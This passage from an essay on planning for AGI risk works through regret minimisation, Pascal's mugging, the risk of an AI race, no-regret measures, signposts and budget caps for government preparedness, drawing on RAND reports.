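| Regret of not preparing | 78 | 0 |

A government's largest possible regret is 2 if it prepares and 78 if it doesn't. Someone who wants to keep the largest regret small would therefore prepare, without needing to estimate a probability. This is a simple form of the argument that it is better to prepare too much for AGI than too little.

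The rule is attractive when nobody trusts the probabilities, but it gives the same answer whether the chance is 10% or one in a million. At one in a million, the government would pay 2 to avoid an average loss of 0.00008. Multiplying each regret by its probability restores the original threshold of 2.5%, the value of p at which 2(1 − p) equals 78p. Comparing regrets shows how much worse one mistake would be than the other, but planners still have to judge how likely each one is.

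### Forty preparations

The rule becomes harder to defend when a government faces many unlikely futures. Suppose there are forty possible disasters, each needing its own preparation at a cost of 2, and at most one of them will happen. Preparing for all of them costs 80. If one then happens, the government loses another 20, for a total of 100, which is what it would have lost by doing nothing. If none happens, it has spent 80 for no benefit.

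Doing nothing now also has the smaller maximum regret. A government that prepares for everything regrets spending 80 if no disaster comes, while one that does nothing has a regret of at most 78. Each of the forty preparations looked like an easy decision when considered separately.

The probabilities also limit how many of these preparations can be worthwhile. Forty futures that exclude each other can't all have a chance above 2.5%, because their chances would add up to more than 100%. If each had a 1% chance, the whole programme would cost 80 and save 32 on average. Sarma and colleagues recognise the problem and warn that people could use the difference between the two kinds of mistake to justify almost any spending on precautions. They add that the losses from excessive caution are easy to overlook, since nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

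### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

A single future can also dominate the calculation. Suppose someone describes a future with a one-in-a-billion chance and a loss of a million billion, on the scale where the earlier disaster had a loss of 100. The average loss is a million, so a measure that cut the loss by 80% would be worth 800,000. The same reduction in an ordinary disaster with a 5% chance would be worth 4. Even if the true chance of the first future were a thousand times smaller, the measure would be worth 800.

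Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. The threat is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh the listener's doubts. Government planners face a milder version when advocates of different projects compete to describe the biggest catastrophe. Nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, so planners end up allocating money according to the size of the claimed disaster.

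If planners ignore every future with a probability below some limit, such as one in 10,000, which futures they ignore depends on how finely they describe them. An analyst who specifies how and in which month a war starts could divide a war with a 1% chance into 200 wars with a 0.005% chance each. All 200 would fall below the limit, so the plan would not account for the war.

Robust decision making can instead give too little weight to the worst outcomes. A common measure, which the lecture slides *Lecture 04* call the domain criterion, is the fraction of futures in which a plan performs well enough. This prevents one enormous loss from dominating the result, but it counts a slightly disappointing year and human extinction as one failure each. A plan that led to extinction in one of 1,000 futures and performed well enough in the rest would score 99.9%. Analysts would have to report the size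 of the worst failures separately.

A better safeguard is to ask where a small probability comes from. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from craters and telescope surveys, so even a very low estimate can justify spending. There is no such evidence for the stranger's threat. There is less evidence about extinction from AI than about asteroid impacts, but forecasters don't generally treat its probability as tiny. Even the median superforecaster in the persuasion tournament gave it a 0.38% chance by 2100. Those who dismiss the risk as Pascal's mugging first have to show that this estimate is far too high.

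### Preparing for a race

Preparing for a future can change its probability, though the examples so far have assumed it doesn't. Suppose a government sees a 5% chance of a dangerous AI race with another country. It expects to lose 5 if it doesn't prepare and 3 if it does. But if its preparations alarm the other country and raise the chance of a race to 15%, it expects to lose 5 whether or not it prepares. If they raise the chance to 30%, it expects to lose 8 by preparing, which is worse than not preparing.

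RAND has compared the pursuit of AGI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has a reason to betray the other although both would do better by cooperating. The United States and China might both hurry because each fears what the other would do with a lead. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasts can help bring about what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly chips were improving became an industry target because every company expected its competitors to keep up. Forecasts of early AGI can similarly attract money and talent that make it arrive sooner.

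This is a problem for RAND's own advice. Sarma and colleagues say that maintaining America's competitive advantage should be one of the government's aims in every scenario, and Chorev and Predd want steps that would "turbocharge" it. A lead might help the United States in each scenario if China's behaviour stayed the same, but Chinese planners can follow the same advice, and then both countries move faster without either gaining much of a lead. Planners should therefore test a measure against other governments' likely responses as well as a list of futures.

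### Spending less on each future

Planners can avoid paying for forty separate preparations by choosing measures that work in several futures. Suppose a measure costs 6 and reduces the loss from 100 to 40 in ten of the forty futures. It is worth its cost if those ten have a combined chance above 10%, or an average above 1% each, whereas the separate preparations needed 2.5% each. Sarma and colleagues recommend government experts who can evaluate AI, systems for tracking its progress and forums for international coordination. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, suggest better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural epidemic. All of these measures should provoke other countries less than a crash programme to build AGI would.

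RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* raises the question of which "no regret" investments would benefit society whether or not a new risk appears. Few measures fully fit that description, because the money and staff could always have been used for something else. Measures that help in many futures also tend to be less effective in any one of them than preparations made specifically for it. For example, experts who evaluate AI could warn that a chip shortage would limit what hospitals can do, but they couldn't replace the missing chips.

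A government can also pay a little now so that it can act quickly later. Suppose the unlikely future has a 1% chance, so the full preparation isn't worth its cost. The government spends 0.1 on a detailed plan and waits for a signpost that has a 60% chance of appearing if the future is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. It buys the full preparation only if the signpost appears. On average it spends 0.31 and loses another 0.52, for a total of 0.83, compared with 1 for doing nothing and 2.2 for preparing immediately.

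Waiting works only if the government can finish preparing after the signpost appears. It could issue emergency instructions to hospitals within days, but building a chip factory or a new unemployment insurance system takes years. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI arrives within a few years, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready. They propose starting now and prioritizing whatever can be done quickly.

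Checklists and rehearsals are among the cheapest ways to plan for unlikely futures. *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy*, a LessWrong post, urges people who work on AI policy to prepare detailed actions for the moment when AI suddenly becomes the most important issue in the world. It also gives a second-hand report that planning based on an earlier version helped some people respond to the Hugging Face attack. That evidence is limited, but most planning methods for AI have never been used in a real emergency. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four rehearsals in which participants acted as a committee of senior American officials and recommended a response to an extreme AI crisis. A rehearsal can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to act, and people can fix that problem even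 if the rehearsed crisis never happens.

Spending limits deal most directly with the forty preparations and with Pascal's mugging. With a budget of 20 for unlikely futures, a government could afford only ten of the forty and would have to compare them. It could divide each measure's expected saving by its cost and fund those with the highest results first. This doesn't require precise probabilities. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) strongly recommends risk matrices, which sort dangers into broad levels of likelihood and severity. A rough ranking would at least separate a future with a 5% chance from one with a 0.01% chance.

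Even if the total budget for unlikely futures is fixed, officials could spend too much of it on one future because the catastrophe described is so large. A limit on the share for any single future would prevent that. The limit needs exceptions for dangers backed by strong evidence, so that a government that learned of an approaching asteroid, for example, could exceed it. Officials could also reserve a small part of the budget for studying futures that nobody has yet examined well enough to rank, to find out whether they should be included in the plan.
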